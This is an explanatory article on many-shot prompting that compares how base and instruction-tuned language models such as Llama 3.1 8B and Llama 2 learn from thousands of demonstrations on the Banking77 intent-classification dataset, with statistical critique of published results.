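# Many-shot prompting of base and instruction-tuned language models: which follow their demonstrations, and why

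## Demonstrations, base models and instruction tuning

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers can adapt a model to a new task by training it further on examples of that task, which changes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. They can also leave the weights unchanged and put demonstrations in the prompt, the text that a user supplies. A demonstration is an input together with its correct output, and a prompt can now hold thousands of them. The change that demonstrations cause in the model's behaviour is called in-context learning.

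Developers often release a model in two versions. The base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token of text. The instruction-tuned model, or tuned model, is the same network after further training to follow requests. Anyone adapting a model through its prompt has to choose between them, and experiments have given conflicting results on which makes better use of a long list of demonstrations.

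### From three examples to a fourth answer

Suppose a bank wants to sort customers' questions by intent, meaning the matter the customer wants dealt with. A prompt with three demonstrations could look like this:

```
Question: Could you assist me in finding my lost card?
Intent: card lost

Question: Tell me why my topup wouldn't go through?
Intent: failed top-up

Question: I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?
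Intent: link to existing card

Question: My top-up was rejected this morning. What happened?
Intent:
```

The three solved questions come from a dataset that Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) published with *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, and the fourth is new.

The prompt ends at "Intent:" and contains no instruction, so the model predicts what is likely to come next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced the model GPT-3, pointed out that a single pretraining document sometimes contains the same small task several times, so a model trained on such documents learns to continue patterns. Here the next item in the pattern is a short label for a banking matter, and "failed top-up" is more likely because the fourth question resembles the second. A program adds the most probable token to the prompt and runs the model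 again, repeating this until the label is complete.

In symbols, a model with weights θ that receives K demonstrations and a new input x gives each possible answer y the probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, y_K, x)$$

Adding demonstrations changes what stands to the right of the bar. θ stays as it was.

Researchers have identified part of the mechanism that lets models follow demonstrations. Language models process text in layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers that completes patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the circuit makes B more probable after the next A. The first head copies into each token some information about the token before it, so the position of B also holds information about A. When A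 appears again, the second head, called the induction head, uses that information to find and retrieve B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a network with only two attention layers, each with one head, could be trained to predict an item's label from earlier item-label pairs.

Literal copying would be of little use to a bank, because customers do not repeat one another word for word, but induction heads can also match more loosely. The experiments in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) used sequences of words from categories such as fruit, furniture and professions. When Llama 3 8B, a base model from Meta, processed a fruit word, some of its heads attended to whatever had followed earlier fruit words. When the experimenters blocked this pattern in 1% of the induction heads, performance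 fell about as far as when they disabled those heads. So at least one base model has a working mechanism for using demonstrations before any instruction tuning.

It is less clear how much of in-context learning induction heads explain. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with another proposed mechanism, function-vector heads, which condense the demonstrated task into a compact internal signal. The early evidence for induction heads came from networks of one to three layers. The measure of in-context learning was how much better a network predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is quite different from accuracy at sorting bank questions.

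### Few-shot and many-shot prompting

The three-example prompt shows only some of the bank's labels. If a customer asks where their new card is, for example, none of the demonstrations shows the right label. The model may produce a sensible phrase, but it has no way to determine the exact label the bank uses. With dozens of labels, the prompt needs dozens of demonstrations just to show each label once.

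For years, many-shot prompts did not fit in a model's context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, so Brown and colleagues used "few-shot" for prompts with as many demonstrations ("shots") as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, meant training the weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *LongICLBench*, a benchmark for long prompts, that a bank question with its label takes about 28 tokens. GPT-3's window would have held around 73 of these demonstrations.

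Many-shot prompting is the same technique with dozens to thousands of demonstrations. It became practical when context windows grew from a few thousand tokens to a million, the size that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered in early 2024. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested that model with up to 8,192 demonstrations on tasks including translation, summarisation, planning and mathematics. On most tasks, the model did considerably better than with a handful of demonstrations. The most informative result was for translation from English into Bemba, a Zambian language with little training text. With one sample translation in the prompt, Gemini scored 28.3 on a standard measure of overlap with a human translation. With 997, it scored 47.2. Fine-tuning the model on the same 997 pairs gave only a slightly higher score, 47.7.

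More demonstrations did not always help. On competition mathematics, accuracy with human-written solutions peaked at about 125 demonstrations and then fell, and Agarwal and colleagues could not fully explain why. Once the number of demonstrations is large, doubling it also nearly doubles the time per answer. The study could not compare base and instruction-tuned models, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and the three other models it covered were commercial products that their makers offered only after instruction tuning.

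*Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats many-shot prompting as a form of test-time adaptation, which means fitting a model to a task while it is in use. Many-shot prompting changes only the prompt, so its effect lasts only while the prompt is present, unlike the effect of fine-tuning, which persists in the model's weights.

### What a base or tuned model has been through

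The labels "base" and "instruct" indicate how far a developer took a model through a sequence of training stages. Two model families with public training recipes illustrate the sequence. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's Llama 3.1, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's family of the same name.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict each next token in web pages, code, academic papers and other text. About half of Llama 3.1's pretraining mix was general knowledge, about a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and the rest was code and text in languages other than English. After pretraining, the Olmo developers added a stage they call midtraining, which used a smaller selection of mathematics, code and question-answering data.

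Long-context extension continues pretraining on longer texts. Developers leave it until late because attention computation grows with the square of the text's length. Olmo 3's long texts came mainly from a collection of scientific PDFs, millions of which exceed 8,000 tokens. The released base models of Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 have both been through this stage, so the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 have the same 128,000-token window. The nominal window size therefore cannot explain differences between them on long prompts.

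Everything after that is post-training, which begins with supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. For many of Llama 3.1's pairs, Meta had the current model generate 10 to 30 responses to an annotator's request and kept the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. Other pairs were synthetic. The model learns only from the response tokens, because training ignores its predictions on the request. Post-training also introduces Llama's chat format, in which special tokens mark whose turn it is and where a message ends.

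Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better. Both developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the newest of these stages. The model writes out a solution, a checker tests the final answer, and training makes solutions like those that passed more likely. Olmo 3 went through this stage, but Llama 3.1 did not, because Meta chose simpler methods.

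| Stage | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | about 15 trillion tokens | up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | no separate stage; a short final phase on high-quality data, after long-context extension | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | about 800 billion tokens (largest model), to a 128K window | 50 or 100 billion tokens, to a 65K window |
| *Release of the base model* | | |
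| Supervised fine-tuning | six rounds, each followed by DPO | separate data for the Instruct and Think versions |
| Preference training | DPO in each round | DPO |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | none | yes |

Base and instruction-tuned models are less distinct than the table suggests. Olmo 3's midtraining data include requests and responses from two instruction-tuning collections, Tulu 3 and Flan, along with worked reasoning from other models. Ettinger and colleagues added this data to prepare the model for post-training, and in a test on an intermediate mix it improved the base model's score on every group of benchmarks. A "base" model of this generation may therefore have already been trained on many instructions. Some developers release no base version of a model, as with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders cannot compare the two versions.

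Instruction tuning does not necessarily involve long prompts. The average example in Llama 3.1's fine-tuning data was 846 tokens long, and 0.11% of the examples were in the long-context category. A prompt that fills the model's context window is about 150 times as long as the average example. If tuning makes Llama better at using thousands of demonstrations, the improvement probably comes from something the model learned on short texts.

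### Recognising a task and learning one

Demonstrations can help in two ways, and a claim that one model "learns better" from them may refer to either. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*.

In task recognition, the demonstrations identify a task that the model can already do. For example, a prompt might contain film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative". The reviews and the two labels are enough to identify sentiment classification, a common task in pretraining text, so the model can do reasonably well even if the labels are assigned at random. It relies on its prior, which is the probability it gives a task or an answer before any demonstrations. Formally, its prediction depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels, but not on how they are paired.

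In task learning, the model learns a rule from the input-label pairs in the prompt. If the labels "positive" and "negative" are replaced with arbitrary symbols such as "@" and "#", reassigned for each prompt, the model's prior doesn't help, and it can learn which symbol goes with praise only from the pairs.

Pan and colleagues tested random labels and arbitrary symbols on 16 classification datasets, using three families of models and up to 32 demonstrations. As they added demonstrations, accuracy stayed roughly flat with random labels but rose with arbitrary symbols, steeply in the largest models and hardly at all in small ones. If that holds for longer prompts, the benefit of going from ten demonstrations to a thousand should come mostly from task learning. All the models were base models, so task learning does not depend on instruction tuning, at least at this scale.

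A harder test is to use demonstrations that contradict the model's prior. Agarwal and colleagues rotated the labels on a set of financial news sentences, so that "negative" became "neutral", "neutral" became "positive" and "positive" became "negative". Gemini was far less accurate with few demonstrations than it was on the normal labels, but came close to that accuracy with many. A model's ability to override its prior with information in the prompt is called in-context steerability.

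### Banking77

Much of the evidence on base and tuned models comes from Banking77, the source of the bank questions above. The dataset contains 13,083 customer queries in English, each labelled with one of 77 intents. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BANKING77* lists 10,003 queries for training, from which experimenters draw their demonstrations, and 3,080 for testing. A random guess is right about 1.3% of the time.

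The task requires both recognition and learning. Intent names like "card lost" are self-explanatory, so a model can recognise much of the task. But Casanueva and colleagues chose fine-grained intents that partly overlap. For example, a failed top-up and a top-up that was reversed after going through are separate intents, but a customer may describe either by saying the money is not there. A model can learn only from examples how the dataset's creators separated such intents. For comparison, BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, reached 83.4% after fine-tuning on ten examples per intent and 93.7% after fine-tuning on the full training set.

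Because there are so many labels, experimenters usually count in shots per class, the number of demonstrations for each label. One shot per class makes 77 demonstrations, and 50 make 3,850. At 70 per class, the 5,390 demonstrations fill Llama 3.1's entire window. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) calculated in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that a window of 4,096 tokens, the size Llama 2 had in 2023, holds only 100 to 162 demonstrations of this kind, or at most about two per class.

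Scores also depend on what counts as an answer. A model that writes "card missing" where the dataset has "card lost" gets no credit, even though the meaning is right. Bertsch and colleagues avoided this with constrained decoding, which restricts the model's output to the permitted labels. Without it, a low score can mean that the model failed to learn the task or only that it used a label outside the list.

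Base models already have circuits for matching patterns, and the larger ones can learn new labels from a few dozen examples. But Upasani and colleagues found that with thousands of demonstrations on Banking77, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did badly while the instruction-tuned version did well. They took this as a sign of how much instruction tuning matters. Does a model need instruction tuning before many demonstrations can steer it reliably?

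## An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with thousands of demonstrations

Upasani and colleagues mainly study how tuned Llama models respond as a prompt grows. They also tested a base model for comparison, to justify leaving base models out of the rest of the paper. The result is in an appendix, as four accuracy figures with two paragraphs of comment.

The experiment used demonstrations chosen at random from Banking77, excluding any that repeated the test question, and tested Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version with the same kind of prompt. The random selection did not balance the labels, so "50 shots per class" is an average here. A prompt with 3,850 demonstrations might contain 60 examples of one intent and 40 of another.

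With 3,850 demonstrations, the base model answered 33.9% of the test questions correctly and the tuned model 80.8%. With 5,390, the most that fit in the context window, the scores were 35.9% and 82.3%. The authors also tried the base model with one to five shots per class and describe its accuracy as "near chance" (chance is about 1.3%), but give no figures.

The tuned model's scores on shorter prompts come from *Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later post on the website of the AI company SambaNova. Each score is the average accuracy over ten random draws of demonstrations. The table combines the two sources, with the standard deviation across draws after the ± sign.

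| Shots per class | Demonstrations | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | not reported | 43% |
| 1 | 77 | "near chance" | 68% ± 1.97 |
| 2 | 154 | "near chance" | 73.3% ± 1.96 |
| 3 | 231 | "near chance" | 74.8% ± 1.35 |
| 4 | 308 | "near chance" | 76.6% ± 1.87 |
| 5 | 385 | "near chance" | 78.2% ± 1.55 |
| 50 | 3,850 | 33.9% | 80.8% ± 2.94 |
| 70 | 5,390 | 35.9% | 82.3% ± 1.51 |

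### The gap and the gains

The tuned model was 46.9 points ahead at 50 shots per class and 46.4 points ahead at 70, so it is clearly the better choice of the two for this task and this prompt. It did almost twice as well with 77 demonstrations as the base model did with 5,390.

The tuned model also scored 43% with no demonstrations, more than the base model scored with any number of them. So a large part of its lead cannot come from using demonstrations better, because it could already do much of the task from the instruction in the prompt.

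Demonstrations raised the tuned model's accuracy from 43% to 82.3%, a gain of 39 points. The base model's accuracy without demonstrations is unknown, but it was probably near chance, since it was still near chance with 385 demonstrations. If so, demonstrations raised the base model's accuracy by about 35 points, nearly as much as they raised the tuned model's.

The tuned model improved much earlier than the base model. It gained 25 points from the first 77 demonstrations, 10 more by 385, and only 4 more by 5,390. The base model gained almost nothing from the first 385, then more than 30 points between 385 and 3,850. There are no reported results for either model within that range, so the base model's rise may have been steady or sudden. The measured gap between the models was widest at 385 demonstrations, at around 77 points, and had shrunk by 30 points by 3,850.

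Between 50 and 70 shots per class, the base model gained 2.0 percentage points and the tuned model 1.5. But a point is harder to gain when fewer errors remain, and the tuned model responded more when the gain is measured as a share of remaining errors. At 50 shots per class, the tuned model was wrong on 19.2% of questions and the base model on 66.1%. The extra demonstrations removed about 8% of the tuned model's errors and about 3% of the base model's.

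Demonstrations clearly improved the base model's answers, raising its accuracy from about 1% to about 34%, but the model did not reach a useful accuracy on this task with a practical number of examples. Whether it "responds to demonstrations" therefore depends on whether the phrase means improving at all or reaching a useful accuracy. The last two rows of the table alone are not enough to show that either model learns faster from demonstrations.

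### Sampling error

The 2-point gain between those two rows may not even show that the base model improved. That depends on the number of test questions, which Upasani and colleagues do not give. They took Banking77 from LongICLBench, which Li and colleagues built with 500 test questions per dataset. If Upasani and colleagues used the same number, a gain of 2.0 points is ten more correct answers.

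For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to which questions happened to be in the test) is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the base model's two scores it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.339 \times 0.661}{500}} \approx 0.021 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.359 \times 0.641}{500}} \approx 0.021$$

The standard error of the difference combines them:

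$$\sqrt{0.021^2 + 0.021^2} \approx 0.030$$

The gain of 2.0 points is smaller than its standard error of 3.0 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 7.9. With all 3,080 test questions in Banking77, the standard error would fall to 1.2 points, and the interval around the same gain would still barely include zero.

This calculation treats the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions. If both tests used the same questions, the uncertainty could be smaller, because a question that is hard in one test tends to be hard in the other. The uncertainty would then depend on how many answers switched between correct and incorrect. A net gain of ten correct answers would be convincing only if fewer than about 26 of the 500 had switched, and replacing thousands of demonstrations probably changes more than that.

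Accuracy also varies with the choice of demonstrations. Across ten draws at 50 shots per class, the tuned model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, larger than either model's gain. Averaging over draws reduces this variation, but the paper does not report how many draws were used for the base model's scores or how much those scores varied.

None of this casts doubt on the gap between the models. With 500 questions, the gap's standard error is about 2.7 points, and the gap is 17 times that size.

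### Two readings of the same result

Upasani and colleagues interpret the comparison differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, they write that base models "perform poorly even at high update magnitudes" (that is, with many demonstrations) and give this as a reason to study tuned models. In the appendix, they cite the base model's rise between 50 and 70 shots per class and conclude that the benefits of many demonstrations are "not exclusive to instruction-tuned models".

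These statements are compatible, because a model can improve a great deal and still be bad at a task. But someone who reads only the main text could easily conclude that many demonstrations do nothing for base models. The appendix is the better guide, although it supports its point with a 2-point rise that could be noise. The rise from near chance to 33.9% is stronger evidence for the same conclusion, because it could not be noise.

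The main text also generalises further than the data allow, because its claim about "base models" comes from testing one model with 8 billion parameters on one dataset. The result is good enough to justify concentrating on tuned models in the paper's own experiments, but it is much weaker as a finding about base models.

Upasani and colleagues explain the gap by suggesting that "alignment", by which they mean instruction tuning, helps a model interpret task instructions and demonstrations. That is plausible, but a model may be good at following a written instruction and no better than its base version at learning from input-label pairs. According to their paper, the prompts contained both demonstrations and a task instruction, with the instruction placed last.

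No experiment in the paper separates these abilities. The authors could have removed the instruction and run both models on demonstrations alone. If the gap had shrunk, following instructions would have accounted for part of it. They could also have replaced the intent names with arbitrary symbols, as Pan and colleagues did, so that only learning from the pairs would help. The most relevant figure they published is the tuned model's 43% without demonstrations. It suggests that much of that model's performance came from following the instruction.

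### What the authors did not report

The third version of the paper still does not include the Banking77 prompt, although it does include the prompts used to generate worked reasoning for a different task. The authors state that they kept the template fixed. This makes the comparison consistent, but the template may suit one model better than the other, and readers can't check whether it does without seeing the wording.

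Other researchers have used quite different prompts for this dataset. Li and colleagues first told the model to predict the intent and choose its answer from the demonstrations, then listed the demonstrations. The prompt in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) begins with a list of all the permitted labels and ends with the required reply format.

The prompt is missing, but judging by the published scores, its instruction probably listed the dataset's labels, unless answers that were merely close also got credit. The tuned model scored 43% with no demonstrations, and it could hardly have guessed the exact names of so many labels. Its score with 77 demonstrations also suggests that it had a list. If the 77 labels are equally common, a random draw of 77 examples misses any given label with probability (76/77)⁷⁷, or about 37%. A model that could use only the labels it had seen would therefore get at most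 about 63% right on average, and the tuned model got 68%. If the base model had the same list, its near-chance scores on short prompts are not simply due to labels missing from the demonstrations.

The authors also do not report how often each model's output was a permitted label. Accuracy is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of valid labels} \times \text{accuracy when the label is valid}$$

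Suppose the base model wrote a permitted label in 44% of its answers to the longest prompts and was right in 82% of those cases. It would score about 36%, close to the reported score, even though it had learned to tell the intents apart quite well. It would also score 36% if it always wrote a permitted label but usually chose the wrong one. Constrained decoding could fix the first problem but not the second.

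A model tested on this dataset may write something other than a permitted label. When Li and colleagues tested the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, it scored 0% with every number of demonstrations from 77 to 385. Gemma was almost certainly giving invalid answers, because picking permitted labels at random would get all 500 questions wrong only about once in 700 attempts, and giving the same label every time would get six or seven right.

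Finally, the comparison covers only one dataset and one pair of models. The authors ran a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on Banking77 and eight other tasks, but only in its tuned version. They also did not repeat the comparison with another way of choosing demonstrations. That choice matters because requiring equal numbers of demonstrations for every label cut the tuned model's accuracy at 70 shots per class from 82.3% to 45.2%, a 37-point drop nearly as large as its lead over the base model.

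Results for other base models are further evidence against attributing the low scores to the lack of instruction tuning. In tests by Li and colleagues, the base version of Qwen 1.5 7B rose from 21.6% with 77 demonstrations to 67.8% with 385, and the base version of Mistral 7B rose from 29.8% to 64.0%. Both did far better with a few hundred demonstrations than Llama 3.1 8B did with more than five thousand. The prompts and the choice of demonstrations differed, so these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the three models. But they do show that a base model can learn to sort most of these bank questions from a few hundred examples.

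## What other comparisons found

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for long prompts, tested the same two Llama models on prompts with up to several thousand demonstrations. The tuned model led by about 4 to 7 points, compared with 46 in Upasani and colleagues' experiment. Of the other studies discussed here, this one comes closest to repeating that experiment. The rest mostly tested one kind of model, used fewer demonstrations or set a different kind of task. Their results range from a clear lead for tuned models to base models sorting nearly nine in ten bank questions correctly.

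### Where tuned models came out ahead

A 2026 study of illicit promotion (online material advertising illegal goods or services) compared base and instruct versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. With 32 demonstrations in the prompt, the instruct versions did better. Because the models come from three developers, this lead is probably not specific to Meta's training. But 32 demonstrations is far fewer than 3,850. On Banking77, Upasani and colleagues' tuned model made most of its gains in the first few hundred demonstrations, while the base model made nearly all of its gains later. If other models behave the same way, a comparison that stops at 32 demonstrations tests the base model before it has made most of its gains.

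Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested whether demonstrations could replace instruction tuning. They prompted base models with examples of an assistant answering requests, then scored the replies to new requests on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a stronger model grades. Three well-chosen examples were enough for a base model to respond usefully, but the tuned versions still scored higher, especially for capable base models. Adding more examples did not reliably raise the base models' scores, and searching for the most helpful examples raised them without closing the gap.

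Unlike sorting bank questions, writing a travel plan has no single right answer, and no list of examples contains a rule that would determine the response. The tuned models had also trained on many requests of this kind. The result is good evidence that demonstrations are a poor substitute for instruction tuning on the kind of task instruction tuning teaches, but much weaker evidence about which model learns more from examples of a new task.

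Comparisons on other tasks are less one-sided. A January 2026 study of mathematics and medical questions reports that base models gain from examples in the prompt, but its results table only weakly supports this, because adding examples lowers the score in roughly half of the entries. It is safer to conclude that examples helped some models on some tasks. In a comparison of 18 models by Irsoy and colleagues, the base and instruct versions each won nine times.

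### Base Llama 2 on the bank questions

Bertsch and colleagues compared many-shot prompting with fine-tuning, using mostly base models. They tested Meta's original Llama 2 7B, which has a context window of 4,096 tokens, and two versions that outside developers had trained further on long texts to extend the window to about 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. They drew demonstrations at random from the training set, scored each model on 250 test questions, and averaged the results over ten draws.

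Their prompt was plainer than the one Upasani and colleagues used. Each demonstration was a line starting with "query:" and a line starting with "intent:", with two equals signs before the next demonstration. The prompt contained no instructions because most of the models had not been trained to follow them.

The table gives each model's best accuracy on Banking77. For the last column, a keyword search picked demonstrations for each test question from the training set, favouring those that shared words with the question.

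| Model | Version | Most demonstrations that fit | Random demonstrations | Demonstrations picked by search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, 4K window | base | 100 | 56.4% | 93.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, 32K window | base | 838 | 82.4% | 94.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, 80K window | base | 1,750 | 88.1% | 94.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | tuned | 860 | 86.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | not stated | not stated | 88.6% | 92.8% |

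With at most 838 demonstrations, the 32K version of Llama 2 matched the 82.3% that the tuned Llama 3.1 8B reached with 5,390. Even the original Llama 2 got more than half of the questions right with 100 demonstrations, while the base Llama 3.1 8B was still near chance with 385.

Mistral is the only model in the table that is definitely instruction-tuned. Bertsch and colleagues used its instruct version because the developer had not published the base version. It scored slightly below the 80K Llama 2, but the standard error of a score near 88% on 250 questions is about 2 points, so the top three scores are too close to rank. The paper does not specify which version of Qwen2.5 7B was used. The name without "Instruct" normally means the base model, but it is safer not to count the 88.6% as a base-model success.

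Bertsch and colleagues say they chose the non-chat version of Llama 2 partly because it performed very similarly to the tuned chat version in their first experiments, but they give no figures. Those experiments can only have used short prompts, since Llama 2's context window holds at most about two Banking77 demonstrations per label. The comparison is therefore evidence against a large gap between the two versions on short prompts, but it doesn't show how they compare with thousands of demonstrations.

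These scores may not be comparable with those from the original experiment, because Bertsch and colleagues used constrained decoding. At each step of the answer, they added a large constant to the score of every token that could continue a permitted label. This would make a base model that tended to invent labels look much better. To measure the effect, they reran the Llama 2 models without the constraint. Accuracy was lower, especially on datasets with many labels, but it still rose with more demonstrations in much the same way. On Banking77 it seemed to level off slightly earlier, which they attributed to the specialised wording of the banking labels.

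Without the constraint, some of what models learn from demonstrations is the list of labels. Bertsch and colleagues gave two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, 50 to 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150, a dataset with 151 intents. Both models' accuracy rose at first, partly because they produced fewer invalid labels. It then levelled off, though the number of invalid labels kept falling. A rise in unconstrained accuracy can therefore reflect both better classification and better knowledge of which labels are allowed.

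### How a base model uses a thousand examples

The last column of the table suggests that the Llama 2 models relied on demonstrations similar to the new question. When the demonstrations were chosen for that similarity, even the 4K version reached 93.2%, close to the 93.7% that BERT reached after fine-tuning on the full training set. Choosing them this way helped most when the prompt was short, adding 51.5 points over a random choice with one demonstration and 4.9 with 1,500. A long random list is likely to contain several similar questions anyway, so selecting them matters less.

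Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the models mostly look up similar examples and reuse their labels. They tested this by limiting how much demonstrations could influence one another. They divided 500 Banking77 demonstrations into blocks of 50 and let each block attend only to itself, the first block in the prompt and the two blocks just before it. The test question could still attend to all 500. Accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 77.5%. It should have fallen much further if the model had been comparing all the demonstrations to work out where one intent ends and the next begins.

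Another test included the test questions in the prompt with their correct labels, so a model only had to find the matching line and copy the answer. With 250 such examples, the two long-context Llama 2 models averaged about 98% to 99% accuracy across Banking77 and Clinic-150. Base models have the induction heads described earlier, which do this kind of matching and copying.

If models get most of their accuracy on Banking77 by looking up similar examples, a base model needs little more than enough demonstrations and a way of giving its answer in the right form to do well. In that case, Llama 3.1 8B probably shouldn't need instruction tuning to sort the same questions, since it is newer than Llama 2 and was trained on much more text. Its low score more likely comes from something in the prompt or the scoring than from an inability to learn from the examples.

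### Base models that score zero

Li and colleagues' results show how unpredictable base models can be when nothing restricts their output. They gave the same Banking77 demonstrations, one to five per label, to eleven open models that they describe as base models. Unlike the Llama 2 prompts above, their prompts included a written instruction.

The last column below shows each model's best F1 score on Few-NERD, another of their tasks, in which a model must find the names in a text and assign each to one of 66 types. F1 combines the share of true names the model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

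| Model | Banking77, 77 demonstrations | Banking77, 154 | Banking77, 385 | Few-NERD, best F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B 32K | 30.2% | 70.4% | 77.2% | 41.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 21.6% | 52.8% | 67.8% | 47.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 29.8% | 43.6% | 64.0% | 50.0 |
| Long-LLaMA-code 7B | 3.0% | 19.4% | 32.6% | 29.4 |
| ChatGLM3 6B 32K | 16.6% | 23.2% | 8.8% | 24.1 |
| Yi 6B 200K | 25.8% | 0% | 1.2% | 44.8 |
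| InternLM2 7B | 5.6% | 0% | 0% | 48.3 |
| RWKV-5-World | 8.6% | 21.2% | 0% | 13.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 7B LongLoRA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

With 385 demonstrations, three of the eleven models got 64% to 77% of the questions right, and six got 1.2% or less. All of them count as base models, so no one could have predicted their scores from that label alone.

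An inability to learn from demonstrations doesn't explain most of the zeros either. Gemma and InternLM2 failed on Banking77 but scored 44.2 and 48.3 on Few-NERD, where the best commercial model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 56.8. Both could follow demonstrations, but not the Banking77 ones in the format used. Yi answered a quarter of the Banking77 questions correctly with 77 demonstrations and none with 154, although its window of 200,000 tokens had room for both. As with Gemma, a score of exactly zero on 500 questions almost certainly means that Yi was writing answers outside the list.

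The same base model can do very well on one dataset and fail on another, so a test on a single dataset can be misleading. The 32K Llama 2, the best of the eleven models on Banking77, scored less than 1 on TacRED, where a model has to name the relation between two people, places or organisations in a sentence. The base version of Mistral scored up to 53.3 on the same task.

Three of the models started from Llama 2, and their developers extended the context window in different ways. With 385 demonstrations they scored 77.2%, 32.6% and 0%. None of them had instruction tuning, so it can't explain the spread. Possible causes include the method of extending the window and the further training text, since one of the three specialises in code. The model that scored 0%, the LongLoRA version, scored zero on all six of the benchmark's tasks. This suggests a basic fault in its setup or output, so its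 score is poor evidence of how well it could learn.

The four commercial models in the study were much larger and had all been instruction-tuned, but three of them still scored worse at some point as demonstrations were added. From 77 to 385 demonstrations, Claude 3 Opus fell from 60.0% to 26.0% and GPT-4o from 80.8% to 71.4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 28.8% to a peak of 82.2%, then dropped to 70.4%. Only GPT-4 Turbo improved at every step, from 73.5% to 84.4%. At 385 demonstrations, a base Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored higher than every commercial model except GPT-4 Turbo.

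Both research groups used a model called 32K Llama 2, which also allows a rough check on the effect of constrained decoding. Bertsch and colleagues, who restricted its output, found that it needed about 500 demonstrations to come within 5% of its best score, or to reach at least 78%. Li and colleagues got 77.2% from 385 demonstrations. They cannot have restricted the output, since a model limited to permitted labels would hardly ever score zero. For this model, then, leaving the output unrestricted lowered the score only slightly once the prompt contained several examples of every label.

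### The order of the demonstrations

Both groups found that the arrangement of the same demonstrations can matter as much as the choice of model. The tests described so far mixed examples of different labels together. Li and colleagues also tried grouping the examples by label, using 123 demonstrations from TacRED. Base Mistral's score fell by 46.5 points and base Qwen's by 12.2. GPT-4 Turbo lost 20.3 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 22.3, so instruction tuning did not protect against the problem. In the visualised results, Mistral and InternLM2 handled only the labels near the end of the prompt.

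Bertsch and colleagues found that sorting demonstrations by label did more harm in longer prompts. With few demonstrations, sorting made almost no difference, because each label had only one or two examples. With 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150, it lowered the score of the 32K Llama 2 by 25.7 points. Random reordering did much less harm, and less in long prompts than in short ones. It changed fewer than half as many answers at 1,000 demonstrations as at 10.

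This may help explain why requiring equal numbers of demonstrations per label cut the tuned model's accuracy from 82.3% to 45.2% in the original experiment. Balance itself should not be harmful, since Li and colleagues and Yen and colleagues both balanced their labels and got high scores from several models. But they built their prompts in rounds, with one example of every label per round. If Upasani and colleagues listed all the examples of one label before moving on to the next, the order could account for much of the drop.

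### The same Llama pair with numbered labels

Yen and colleagues designed their benchmark to work with base models, which were difficult to test on most long-prompt benchmarks because those relied on instructions alone. Its in-context learning score is the average accuracy on five datasets: Banking77, Clinic-150, a digital-assistant dataset with 68 intents, and two versions of a question-sorting task, one with 6 labels and one with 50. Each dataset supplied 500 test questions.

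One comparison replaced every label with a random whole number, both in the demonstrations and in the correct answers. "Card lost" might become 41 and "failed top-up" 7. A model can then learn what 41 means only from the demonstrations, so this tests task learning, and the model's prior can contribute little.

Prompts ranged from 8K to 128K tokens (K = 1,024). For Banking77, the shortest held a few hundred demonstrations and the longest several thousand, about the same range as in the original experiment. Yen and colleagues used the chat format for tuned models and plain text for base models. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

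| Prompt length in tokens | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8K | about 64% | 71.3% |
| 16K | about 70% | 76.4% |
| 32K | about 72% | 77.9% |
| 64K | about 76% | 81.4% |
| 128K | just under 80% | 83.9% |

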